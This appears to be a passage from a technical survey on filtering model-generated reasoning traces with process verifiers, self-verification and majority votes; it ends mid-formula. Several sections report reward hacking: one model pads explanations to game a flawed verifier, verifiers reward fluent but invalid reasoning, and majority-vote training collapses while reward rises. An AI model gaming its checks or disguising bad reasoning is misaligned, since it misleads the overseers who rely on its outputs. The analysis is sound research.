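In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of labels needed by starting with models that already reason well. Their verifier, ThinkPRM, writes a critique of the solution and gives a verdict on each step.

ThinkPRM was trained on 1,000 critiques of PRM800K solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview. These were chosen by rejection sampling, which kept only critiques that followed the required format, stayed under a length limit and matched the human label on every step. The process used about 8,000 step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first mistake in a maths solution, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than conventional process verifiers trained on about 100 times as many labels.

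Without fine-tuning, the models were unreliable judges. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift their scores by 3 to 4 points. They sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of judging the solution. Fine-tuning the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took 4.5 hours on one GPU.

Any wrong labels in PRM800K also affect this method, because the filter then rejects critiques that judge the step correctly and keeps those that repeat the human labeler's mistake.

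| Source of step labels | Example | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| People | PRM800K | 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions |
| Rollouts | *Math-Shepherd* | Several continuations from each step of about 440,000 solutions |
| Rollouts and model judges | *Fin-PRM* | Eight continuations and several judgements per step on 3,000 traces, plus expert explanations |
| Model critiques that match human labels | ThinkPRM | 8,000 human labels and 1,000 critiques |

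A verifier that needs few labels to train can take a lot of compute to run. A conventional process verifier scores all the steps in a single pass, whereas ThinkPRM writes a critique, typically of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At 3,000 tokens per trace, filtering 600,000 traces, the number DeepSeek kept for R1, would mean generating 1.8 billion tokens. The total could be higher because R1's traces are much longer than the solutions in PRM800K.

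### Turning step scores into a decision

A process verifier gives a trace one score per step, so the pipeline needs a rule for combining them. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. Zhu and colleagues take the mean and add a separate score for the whole trace. A third option is to use the lowest score, on the assumption that the weakest step determines the quality of the whole solution.

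These rules can disagree about the same trace. Suppose a verifier gives five steps the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9.

| Rule | Combined score | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.84 | Accept | Accept |
| Minimum | 0.60 | Accept | Reject |
| Product | 0.39 | Reject | Reject |

The product of the step scores also penalises length. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for a five-step trace and 0.36 for a twenty-step trace. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore discard the longer trace even though its steps score just as well. Since long traces tend to come from hard questions, filtering by the product can remove the examples that mattered most in the earlier filtering experiments.

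The mean has the opposite weakness, because one bad step barely lowers it. If one step in twenty scores 0 and the rest score 0.95, the mean is still 0.90. That may be acceptable if the trace later corrects the mistake, as reasoning traces often do. Filtering by the minimum or the product would reject the trace either way. A verifier trained only on labels up to the first mistake, such as those in PRM800K, also hasn't been trained to judge the steps after it.

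The developer must then choose between a fixed threshold and a fixed number of traces. With a threshold, the size of the training set changes whenever the verifier's scores drift. Keeping the top k traces overall fixes the size, but the highest-scoring traces tend to come from easy questions. Keeping the top k for each question preserves the mix of questions, but it accepts bad traces on any question the generator can't solve. Combining a low threshold with a limit per question helps remove those bad traces and limits the share of easy questions.

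### The top 1,000 finance traces

Zhu and colleagues tested their verifier as a filter. Qwen3-8B generated several traces for each question in the CFLUE training set. The researchers kept the 1,000 traces that each verifier scored highest, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each selection, and tested the resulting models on new CFLUE questions.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.3% |
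| 1,000 random traces | 43.8% |
| Top 1,000 from a 7B maths verifier | 56.5% |
| Top 1,000 from a 72B maths verifier | 57.1% |
| Top 1,000 from Fin-PRM | 58.2% |

Every verifier beat random selection by at least 12.7 points, a much larger gain than any answer filter produced in the OpenThoughts experiments. All the selected sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Fin-PRM, the verifier trained for finance, beat the larger maths verifier by only 1.1 points. Zhu and colleagues report one score per selection, with no spread across training seeds, so that gap could be chance. Fin-PRM may also have had an advantage because it was trained on traces for questions in the same training set and may have seen some of the right answers.

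The experiment doesn't test the simplest alternative, which is to filter traces by their final answers. CFLUE questions are multiple choice and come with answers, so a few lines of code could have rejected every trace with a wrong answer. Without a comparison against 1,000 random traces with correct answers, we can't tell how much of the gain came from judging steps.

Another result suggests that the verifier's ability to judge correctness may not fully explain why the traces it selects are useful for training. When the 7B maths verifier chose the best of up to 16 answers to each question, its advantage shrank as the number of answers grew, and it eventually did worse than taking the most common answer. Yet the traces it selected were nearly as good for training as Fin-PRM's. Perhaps it is easier to find 1,000 good traces in a large pool than to pick the right answer to one question. The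 verifier may also have tended to select clear, well-organised traces, which could help a student even if they are wrong. Comparing the length, format and difficulty of the selected and random traces would help separate these explanations.

### Checking each step with logic

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks steps written in ordinary language without training a scoring model. A language model translates each step into a logical formula, and the Z3 solver tests whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. A trace passes if every step follows from premises that don't contradict one another.

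In one example, the first step of a trace is that Charlie was born in 2005, and the second is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The second step doesn't follow until the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.

By Feng and colleagues' own formula, the claim "at most 15" is compatible with this premise, which sets the age at 18 or below. Z3 would therefore classify the step as unsupported, although the paper calls it contradictory. When a step is unsupported, the system looks for a premise that would support it, and a language model may invent one. A second model reviews the premises to catch invented ones. On a set of tax-law questions, it judged 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

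The system rejects most traces, and on two of the three datasets it rejects most of the traces with right answers. The last two columns below are calculated from the published pass rates, the share of correct answers among accepted traces, and the overall accuracy.

| Dataset | Traces accepted | Right-answer traces accepted | Wrong-answer traces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 56% | 11% |
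| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 26% | 22% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 17% | 10% |

Some of the rejected traces with right answers surely contain bad reasoning, so not all of these rejections are mistakes. But on BioASQ the system accepts right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, so its verdict is weak evidence of whether an answer is correct.

To test VeriCoT as a filter, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write traces, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either random traces or traces that had passed VeriCoT's check. Compared with random traces, verified traces raised accuracy from 78.5% to 79.7% on BioASQ and from 47.3% to 51.1% on ProofWriter. They call this an average gain of 3%, though the mean of the two differences is 2.5 points. They attribute the gain to the larger share of correct answers among verified traces. The larger gain on ProofWriter supports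 that explanation, because the check separates right answers from wrong ones much better there.

If the gain comes from correct answers, a reference would provide them with less effort wherever one exists. Feng and colleagues recommend their method for cases without references. The method also needs many traces. At the pass rate for tax law, getting 1,000 accepted traces means generating about 6,600, and the accepted traces will lack steps that are hard to express in logic.

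### What makes a learned verifier accurate

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studies which parts of a verifier's training matter most. Its verifiers judge code by reading it, for use when tests are missing or too resource-intensive to run. Each example gives the verifier a programming problem with two to five solutions, and the verifier has to pick the only one that passes every test. Guessing would succeed 32.1% of the time.

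The full method uses reinforcement learning to train the *verifier*. The verifier writes a long chain of reasoning before it chooses, and it learns from its own latest attempts, both right and wrong. On average over four test sets, it chose correctly 44.4% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters, 65.1% with 7 billion and 80.5% with 14 billion. Venkatkrishna and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time.

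| Ingredient removed | Points lost at 1.5B | Points lost at 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning before the verdict | 9.0 | 26.3 |
| Fresh attempts during training | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| Learning from wrong attempts | about 12 | about 13 |

The first row overstates the effect of long reasoning, because the verifier without it also started from a different model and could write only a quarter as much. When both had the same length limit, long reasoning still made more difference at 14 billion parameters (8.4 points) than at 1.5 billion (2.4 points).

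The last row shows the risk of training a verifier with rejection sampling alone. At 1.5 billion parameters, the verifier trained only on correct verdicts was hardly better than guessing, and more attempts at test time didn't make up for the loss at any model size. Khalifa and colleagues got good results from accepted critiques alone, but they tested a different task and compared their verifier with different alternatives, so the two findings don't conflict directly.

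On a limited budget, a larger verifier trained with a simplified method did better than a smaller one trained with the full method. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained the simplified way, on a fixed set of preferred and rejected attempts, cost about $7 per training step and chose correctly about 74% of the time. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained with the full method cost about $8 per step and chose correctly only 44.4% of the time. At 14 billion parameters, the full method cost about $37 per step.

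All the verifiers did worse when the wrong programs were nearly right. The best 14-billion-parameter verifier chose correctly 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests, but only 66.8% when they passed 70% to 90%. A strong generator's wrong programs are mostly of this nearly right kind. A filter must also handle questions for which every candidate program is wrong, and this evaluation leaves those out. A verifier that reliably picks the best of five programs may still accept one when all five are wrong, so anyone using it as a filter should measure its error rates on single traces.

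### Errors that the totals conceal

*New generators* can make a verifier almost useless without an obvious warning. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weaker generators but only 17% from stronger ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct traces from either generator, and an upgrade raises the generator's share of correct traces from 50% to 80%. The acceptance rate rises from 61% to 89%, and the precision of the training set rises from 74% to 81%. Although both figures rise, filtering now improves precision by only one percentage point, from 80% to 81%.

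*Aletheia* seems to contradict this, because its verifiers lost only about 5 points when the programs came from stronger models. But the wrong programs in that experiment still failed at least half of their tests, so the mistakes came from stronger models without being harder to detect. In a real upgrade, the mistakes also become harder to detect.

*New subjects* affect verifiers less predictably. Lightman and colleagues tested their maths verifiers on 234 recent exam questions, using them to choose the best of 100 solutions to each. The process verifier got 72.9% right overall, compared with 61.3% for majority voting, so it worked well on chemistry and physics. The outcome verifier did worse than majority voting on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams. Each exam had only 45 to 60 questions, but the results show that even a small change of material can remove a learned verifier's advantage.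 A maths verifier's poor performance at picking finance answers fits the same pattern.

A verifier can reject many valid solutions while the set it accepts looks excellent. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward model AceMath-7B-RM wrongly accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If 60% of the generator's traces are correct, about 98% of the accepted traces will be correct, so checking a sample of them will reveal few errors. But more than a third of the rejected traces will be correct too. The incorrect responses in that study were artificial corruptions, so the reward model may accept more than 2.0% of a model's natural mistakes.

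Those figures don't show which correct solutions the model rejected. They probably include solutions that use valid methods rare in its training data, since a learned verifier can only judge validity from what it has learned. Difficulty also matters. In the study of weaker and stronger generators, the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A filter with those error rates would remove about half of the good traces for the hardest problems, where good traces are scarcest.

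A verifier can give a fluent trace a high score even when its logic is bad. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model against a process verifier, then rephrased the model's responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so that part of the gain had come from the wording. In another experiment, a small model trained with a process verifier's scores as its reward fell from 71.1% to 31.2% accuracy on grade-school maths. A verifier that rewards wording during reinforcement learning can also select for it in a single round of filtering.

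The preference can start in the labels. Besides its step labels, Fin-PRM learns a label for the whole trace, which is positive if

(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + 1.5 × (share of relevant financial concepts mentioned) > 1.25

A trace with the wrong answer gets a positive label if it mentions more than 83% of the relevant concepts. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights in this labelling rule to penalise right answers with little financial grounding, but a trace with the right answer needs to mention only a sixth of the concepts to get a positive label. The rule can therefore train the verifier to reward the vocabulary of a good explanation even when the conclusion is wrong.

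### An experiment with an exact score for explanations

Such preferences are hard to study because researchers usually have no exact measure of good reasoning to compare the verifier with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task where a program can compute one. A model explains why a policy allowed or blocked an action by naming which of ten features mattered. Because the policy is code, the program can find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The exact score rewards an explanation for naming the features in such a set and penalises it for naming irrelevant ones.

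The researchers built several flawed verifiers and used each to train a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, while recording the exact score in the background. One checks only whether the named features are sufficient to guarantee the decision. A model can satisfy it by naming almost every feature, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added.

The model learned to do this. In the first run, the flawed verifier's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and the average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5. In a second run, the average number of features named rose to 8.6 and the exact score fell to 0.639. Two runs trained on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.838 and 0.905, so the task was learnable and the flawed verifier caused the decline.

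Other verifier flaws did little damage. In one run, the verifier was a language model that read the explanations and identified the features they named. That run finished at 0.865, level with the runs that used the exact score. The researchers had expected the model being trained to exploit this verifier, because early in training the verifier scored explanations higher than they deserved. But it usually ranked them in the right order, and in a direct measurement it scored the worse of two explanations higher only 9.0% of the time.

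The main result recurred, but with a smaller effect, in ten further runs with other software, models and settings. The sufficiency check lowered the exact score in all ten, by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. Seven of the ten losses exceeded two standard errors. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller effect, including the size of the trainable component and numerical precision, but none accounted for it.

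On pairs of explanations written for the test, the sufficiency check ranked the worse one higher 20.8% of the time. This error rate applies directly to filtering, where a developer might use the check to keep the better of two traces, because the measurement involved no training. The rate could be lower for an ordinary generator, since the test pairs deliberately included padded explanations. It wouldn't be zero, because the model was already naming five or six features at the start, and in one of the published examples only three determined the decision.

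### Selecting on how the reasoning reads

A verifier that reads the steps influences which reasoning enters the training set, as well as which answers. A student model trained on that set may learn to write reasoning that the verifier would rate as sound, whether or not it is. That would make the student's mistakes harder for people and other models to notice.

A single round of filtering can push in this direction even though the generator never changes. Suppose a pool of 1,000 traces contains 500 good ones, 100 bad ones that read well, and 400 bad ones with visible mistakes. The verifier accepts 90% of the good traces, 30% of the bad ones that read well, and 5% of the others, which makes 450, 30 and 20. The student sees fewer mistakes, because 90% of the training set is good, up from 50% of the pool. But 60% of the remaining bad traces read well, up from 20% before filtering.

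In reinforcement learning, this pressure can act at every update. Developers can remove it by hiding the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward, so that the reward depends only on the answer or a test result. Training can still change the reasoning, because the reasoning affects the answer, but looking convincing does not raise the reward. When filtering traces, developers can do the same by selecting on answers or tests alone and using the process verifier only to study the traces. However, right answers reached through invalid steps then stay in the training data.

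Neither filtering experiment in this section shows that a single round of selection teaches a student to disguise bad reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured only whether the student's answers were right. Feng and colleagues also ran VeriCoT on the students' own traces, which provides a partial test. If selection had taught the students to satisfy the check, those trained on verified traces should have passed it more often than those trained on random ones. The pass rate was 22.9% for both on BioASQ, and on ProofWriter it was slightly lower after training on verified traces (23.2%, compared with 24.6%).

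Feng and colleagues next applied stronger pressure by training the students on pairs of traces, pushing them towards the one that had passed and away from the one that had failed. This did raise the pass rate, to 26.8% on BioASQ and 27.8% on ProofWriter, but accuracy changed by less than a point on each. On BioASQ, the share of correct answers among passing traces fell from 85.5% to 83.5%. Much of the rise in pass rate could come from better logic on questions the students already answered correctly, or from a style that is easier to translate into formulas. To tell the two apart, people would have to read the traces without knowing which ones had passed.

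Reinforcement learning after filtering could strengthen a model's habit of polished but invalid reasoning, as it strengthened cheating in the *Countdown-Code* experiment. The risk is greater if the reward comes from the same process verifier used to select the traces. Using a different verifier for the reward reduces the risk if the two score traces differently. A pipeline can also require each trace to pass both an outcome check and a process check before it enters the training set.

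## Models that check their own traces

Self-verification needs no reference answers, tests or second model, so a developer can use any question, including ones nobody has solved. It can work because judging a solution is sometimes easier than producing one, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake in checking a trace as it did in writing it.

### When judging is easier than solving

Solving a large Sudoku puzzle can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires reading each row, column and box. An equation may take a page to solve, but you can check the answer in one line by substituting it back in.

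Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage with the *generation-verification gap*:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator and g is the verifier, which are the same model in self-verification. J(f) is the average score of the generator's answers, which equals its accuracy if right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The verifier gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns that score into a weight. For a filter, the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, so the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

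In one worked example, a model gives five answers to a problem asking how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. Three of them are correct, at $10. When the model judges its own answers, it accepts two of the correct ones and a wrong one that adds an invented $2 bonus. The share of correct answers rises from 60% before filtering to 66.7% after.

In the earlier notation, the gap is precision minus p for each question, averaged over questions. A training set's overall precision can also rise because easy questions supply more of the accepted traces, but the gap does not include that effect.

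By the earlier odds formula, the gap on a question is positive whenever the judge accepts a larger share of good traces than of bad ones, which means its false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves the same condition for a model that checks each step and retries the ones it rejects, assuming unlimited retries and the same error rates at every step. A judge only slightly better than chance therefore helps, though perhaps not enough to justify running it.

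Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and had a model judge each answer once. Most medium and large models had a positive gap on maths problems. The smallest models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, had no gap or a negative one with nearly every judging method.

Models of every size showed almost no gap on trivia questions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering changed this by at most 0.3 points. A model can't check an answer against a fact it hasn't learned. The sudoku results were more surprising, because checking a solution is easy in principle but seemed too hard for the smaller models. On 4 × 4 puzzles, Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had no gap, while filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%.

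These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their answers were limited to 512 tokens, so the size at which the gap appears may differ for current reasoning models. The comparison between generators and judges probably holds more widely. As with learned verifiers, a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to catch. Filtering raised accuracy by more than 20 points when Qwen2-72B judged answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by about 2 points when it judged its own. When the small model judged the large one's answers, accuracy fell by 3 or 4 points.

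### Asking for a verdict or counting votes

A model can check its own traces by *prompted judging*, which asks the model about one trace at a time, or by *majority agreement*, which accepts the traces with the most common answer. The two methods require different amounts of compute and make different errors.

Counting votes takes no model calls beyond the original samples, but like an answer checker, it ignores the steps and needs answers that a program can compare. It also accepts some traces for every question unless the developer requires a minimum share of the votes. A prompted judge can read the steps and reject every trace for a question, but it takes at least one extra call per trace. It may also be too generous. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model.

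For a given question, majority agreement tends to accept either only traces with the right answer or only traces with a wrong one. Suppose 40% of the traces reach the right answer and the others scatter over many wrong ones. With enough samples, the right answer is the most common, and every accepted trace has it. If 40% reach the same wrong answer and only 30% the right one, every accepted trace is wrong, and drawing more samples only makes that outcome more predictable.

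*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. Gupta and Joshi report wrong majorities on 25.9% of questions in MATH500 and 73.3% in AIME 2024. A developer who relies on majority votes therefore gets the least accurate labels on hard questions, which earlier experiments suggest are the most valuable for training.

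### Self-Verified Distillation

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tested prompted judging as a filter. They took 53,125 maths, 26,041 science and 9,168 coding questions from OpenThoughts and discarded the answers. In the main experiments, they used Qwen3-4B, a model already trained to reason, as the generator, judge and student.

The model writes eight traces per question, and each trace goes through three checks. The *cycle-consistency* check gives the model only the answer and has it guess the question. Another call then compares the guess with the real question. The *factual* check looks for wrong facts, calculations and logic. For the *correctness* check, the model works out its own solution and accepts the trace only if it fully solves the question. Each check runs five times, and a trace must pass every run. If several traces pass for a question, only the first enters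 the training set.

The table shows the change in Qwen3-4B's score after training, averaged over two test benchmarks per subject. (The gains of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points in the paper's abstract are sums over the two benchmarks.)

| Subject | Trained on unfiltered traces | Trained on traces that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | +2.4 | +8.4 |
| Science | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| Code | −1.6 | +4.2 |

Training on its own unfiltered code traces made the model worse than it was before. In maths and science, even unfiltered traces helped, so the filter accounts only for the difference between the columns, about 6 points in maths and 2 in science.

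Lee and Liang also tried a simpler filter, asking the model five times whether the answer is correct. This gained 4.9 points in maths, compared with 8.4 for the full set of checks. They conclude that the structure of the checks matters, but the full filter also collects fifteen verdicts per trace instead of five, which could explain some of the difference. Training on every accepted trace instead of only the first for each question also reduced the gain to 4.9 points, possibly because easy questions have more accepted traces and so take up more of the training set.

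The size of the maths gain is uncertain because much of it comes from one result on AIME 2026. With eight traces per question, the model trained on filtered traces scored 61.0% when each check ran once or three times, and 69.3% when each ran five times. The model trained on unfiltered traces scored 62.3%. The 8-point jump between three and five runs is probably partly due to chance, and Lee and Liang used one training seed. On the four maths benchmarks used for validation, the filter's advantage over unfiltered traces was only 1.2 points.

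The science result is even weaker. The settings with the best validation scores, four traces per question and one run of each check, gained 2.3 points on the test benchmarks, less than the gain from training on unfiltered traces.

The same method also improved the average score in every subject when Lee and Liang applied it to a smaller and a larger model.

| Model | Maths | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
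| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

Not all of this improvement reflects better reasoning. Most of the smallest model's gain in science came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test, where its score rose from 16.7% to 26.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model may mainly have learned to give a valid answer. Similarly, some models in Song and colleagues' experiments improved by more than the gap could explain because training had taught them the required answer format. Lee and Liang do not report training the 0.6- and 8-billion-parameter models on unfiltered traces, so how much of those models' gain came from filtering is unknown.

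The method takes many model calls. The cycle-consistency check needs two calls and each of the others needs one, so the maximum per question is

8 traces + (8 traces × 4 calls × 5 repeats) = 168 calls

The maths questions alone could take up to 8.9 million calls. Stopping at a trace's first rejection would save many of these, as would moving to the next question once a trace has passed. When Lee and Liang used the same checks at test time instead, each new problem could take 168 calls. The trained model needed one call per problem and scored higher in five of six comparisons.

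### How much fifteen verdicts add

Requiring a model to accept a trace in every one of fifteen checks is a powerful filter if the verdicts are independent. Suppose that 10% of the traces for a set of hard questions are good, and that the model accepts a good trace 98% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. After one check, only 15% of the accepted traces are good. The chance of passing all fifteen is 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 0.74 for a good trace and 0.6¹⁵ ≈ 0.0005 for a bad one, which raises precision to 99.4%.

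Repeated verdicts from one model are not independent, because they all draw on the same knowledge. One chemistry question used by Lee and Liang asks which statements about white phosphorus are true. One statement gives its bond angle as 109°28′, the usual angle in tetrahedral molecules, but the real angle is 60°. A model that has learned only the general rule will accept the false statement when it writes the trace. The trace will pass the cycle-consistency check because it answers the right question. It will probably pass the other checks too, because the model would use the same rule to look for errors and work out its own solution.

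The next table shows the effect on 1,000 traces. In this example, 10% of the bad traces depend on a mistake that the model always repeats when it judges them.

| Type of trace | Number written | Accepted by one verdict | Accepted by fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 98 | 74 |
| Bad, judged inconsistently | 810 | 486 | 0.4 |
| Bad, always judged correct | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Precision after fifteen verdicts is now 45%, and more repeats would only lower it by removing more good traces. This failure is easy to miss because the filter rejects more than 80% of the traces and its verdicts on the accepted ones all agree, so it looks strict and reliable.

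No one knows how common such mistakes are in practice. Lee and Liang judged their filter by the student's scores, not by comparing the accepted traces with reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Repeated calls to a single model probably overlap even more. If fifteen verdicts were worth two independent ones, 36% of the bad traces in the first example would pass.

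Varying the checks should help more than repeating them. Song and colleagues had one 7-billion-parameter model score answers using three judging methods, and the scores correlated only weakly, between 0.18 and 0.39. Requiring answers to pass several methods widened the gap in almost every case. The cycle-consistency check is useful for the same reason, since it can catch an answer to the wrong question that the other checks might miss. But changing the prompt can't give the model facts it never learned.

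### When agreement becomes the reward

The clearest failures of majority agreement come from reinforcement learning experiments that reward it. The model attempts a question several times, and the attempts that match the most common answer earn the reward. Training then makes that answer more likely, whether or not it is right.

Rewarding a model's attempts when they match its own majority answer can help at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this raised a maths model's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, although they warn that the model may have seen those problems before. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong attempts differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly received no reward.

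That 92% would be misleading for a filter. Suppose all sixteen attempts at a question are wrong and four of them share the most common answer. The vote accepts those four and correctly rejects the other twelve, so 75% of its verdicts are right. But only the four accepted attempts enter the training set, and all of them are wrong, so the vote's precision on that question is zero.

With longer training, the reward can rise while accuracy falls. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way often improved and then got sharply worse. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. The model can get a higher reward by repeating a common answer than by reasoning better, and it eventually gave the same answer to every question in a batch. Every attempt then agreed with the majority, so the reward didn't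 reflect the drop in accuracy.

Other groups have found the same problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in maths remained stable through long training on majority votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose majority answers on AIME 2025 were nearly all wrong from the start. As training went on, its attempts agreed with each other more and its accuracy fell to zero.

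Average accuracy may not reveal the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models in which training on majority votes caused the models to lose the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and newly learn only 0.7%, yet average accuracy stayed level or rose. This can happen if, for example, a model starts with 70% of its attempts right on five problems and 30% right on another five, where most of its wrong attempts give the same answer. If training makes the model always give its majority answer to each problem, its accuracy goes to 100% on the first five and 0% on the others. The average stays at 50%, but the model can no longer solve half of the problems.

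Researchers still disagree about when majority votes can replace real checks. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls the question unsettled and examines whether the errors in a batch push the model in the same direction. If they don't, many could cancel out. This cancellation would help explain why training can succeed for a while with so many wrong labels, but it offers little protection against a mistake that recurs across questions.

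A single round of filtering can't collapse in this way because the generator stays frozen. It can still produce the split between problems in the example, since the vote accepts only right traces for the first five problems and only wrong ones for the rest. Repeated rounds add to the effect. When Song and colleagues repeatedly filtered and fine-tuned with prompted judging, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance that at least one of many attempts was right also fell, which suggests that the models were losing rare correct answers.

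Some methods make training on votes more stable without outside information. Ye and colleagues excluded the answer from the training update, so the model could earn more reward only by changing its reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for ordinary majority voting and 43.9% for rewards based on reference answers. The method avoided the collapse, but it can't correct the majority answer when it is wrong.

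### Training the model to judge

A better judge would widen the gap, but training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewarded the model for solving maths problems, and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. The researchers measured how often each model correctly judged solutions written by another model.

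| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judgement and made the middle-sized model's worse. At 7 billion parameters, though, it improved judgement almost as much as training to judge did, so the choice between them may not matter for larger models. Yu and colleagues similarly found that in models with at most 16 million parameters, reinforcement learning on final answers improved accuracy without reliably reducing errors in judging.

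Learning to judge also made the models better at solving problems. From smallest to largest, the models trained only to judge averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% across six maths benchmarks, while those trained to solve averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The largest model also used about a quarter as many tokens after training to judge.

This method still needs reference answers, because the labels for training the judge came from comparing the model's answers with them. Chen and colleagues also discarded every question on which all of the model's attempts were wrong, so the judge wasn't trained on the questions where the model is most likely to repeat its own mistakes.

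The trained judges are also too inaccurate to filter traces for hard questions on their own. If a judge accepts 70% of good traces and 30% of bad ones, and 10% of the traces are good, only 21% of those it accepts will be good. Chen and colleagues did not use their judges to select training data.

### Adding a little outside checking

A small amount of independent evidence can correct mistakes that the model would otherwise keep repeating. The results below again come from reinforcement learning on majority votes, but a filter could also use the same checks.

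One way to check the majority answer is to require a proof, using the pipeline mentioned earlier that translates answers into formal statements and proves them. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on its verdicts worked about as well as training on reference answers, with average scores over nine benchmarks of 35.40 and 35.56 in one comparison. This was true even though only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, so an imperfect outside check can still be valuable.

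A developer can also pay people to answer some of the questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared ways of choosing which questions to label, and reported that labeling a targeted 20% of them prevented collapse, while labeling a random 20% did not.

Labels correct more errors when they go to questions where the majority answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions and the majority answer is wrong on 25.9% of them, as on MATH500. Labelling 2,000 questions at random would correct about 520 wrong majority answers and leave about 2,070. If all 2,000 labels went to questions with a wrong majority answer, only 590 would remain. Nobody can target that precisely without already knowing the answers, but a developer could start with questions where a different model reaches another answer or where the prompted judge rejects the majority answer. The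 majority's share of votes is less useful, because a mistake the model makes consistently also gets a large share.

An unreliable external check can do harm if the pipeline treats its result as final. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* used external tools to check attempts and gave those that passed more weight in the vote on the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the attempts this check accepted were right. The weighted vote still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but rejecting every attempt that failed the check made the results worse. A developer with a check this unreliable could use it to weight the vote on each question's answer, then keep the traces that reach the winning answer.

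## Measuring a verifier's errors and keeping it up to date

A developer can measure a verifier's errors by checking a random sample of its verdicts with a more trusted method. The sample must include both rejected and accepted traces. The results go out of date when the generator or the verifier changes.

### The audit

Before sampling, the developer decides whether a good trace needs valid reasoning or only the right answer, because the verifier's error rates depend on this choice. The audit then has five steps.

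1. Run the verifier on a large batch of traces from the current generator and save every verdict. Keep crashes and timeouts apart from rejections.
2. Draw one random sample from the accepted traces and another from the rejected ones.
3. Have the trusted method, usually people who know the subject, judge both samples without seeing the verifier's verdicts.
4. Scale each sample up to the size of the group it came from, and compute both error rates.
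5. Repeat this for each subject and level of difficulty.

If the verifier accepts A traces and rejects R, and the shares of good traces in the two samples are a and r, then

TPR = A·a / (A·a + R·r)

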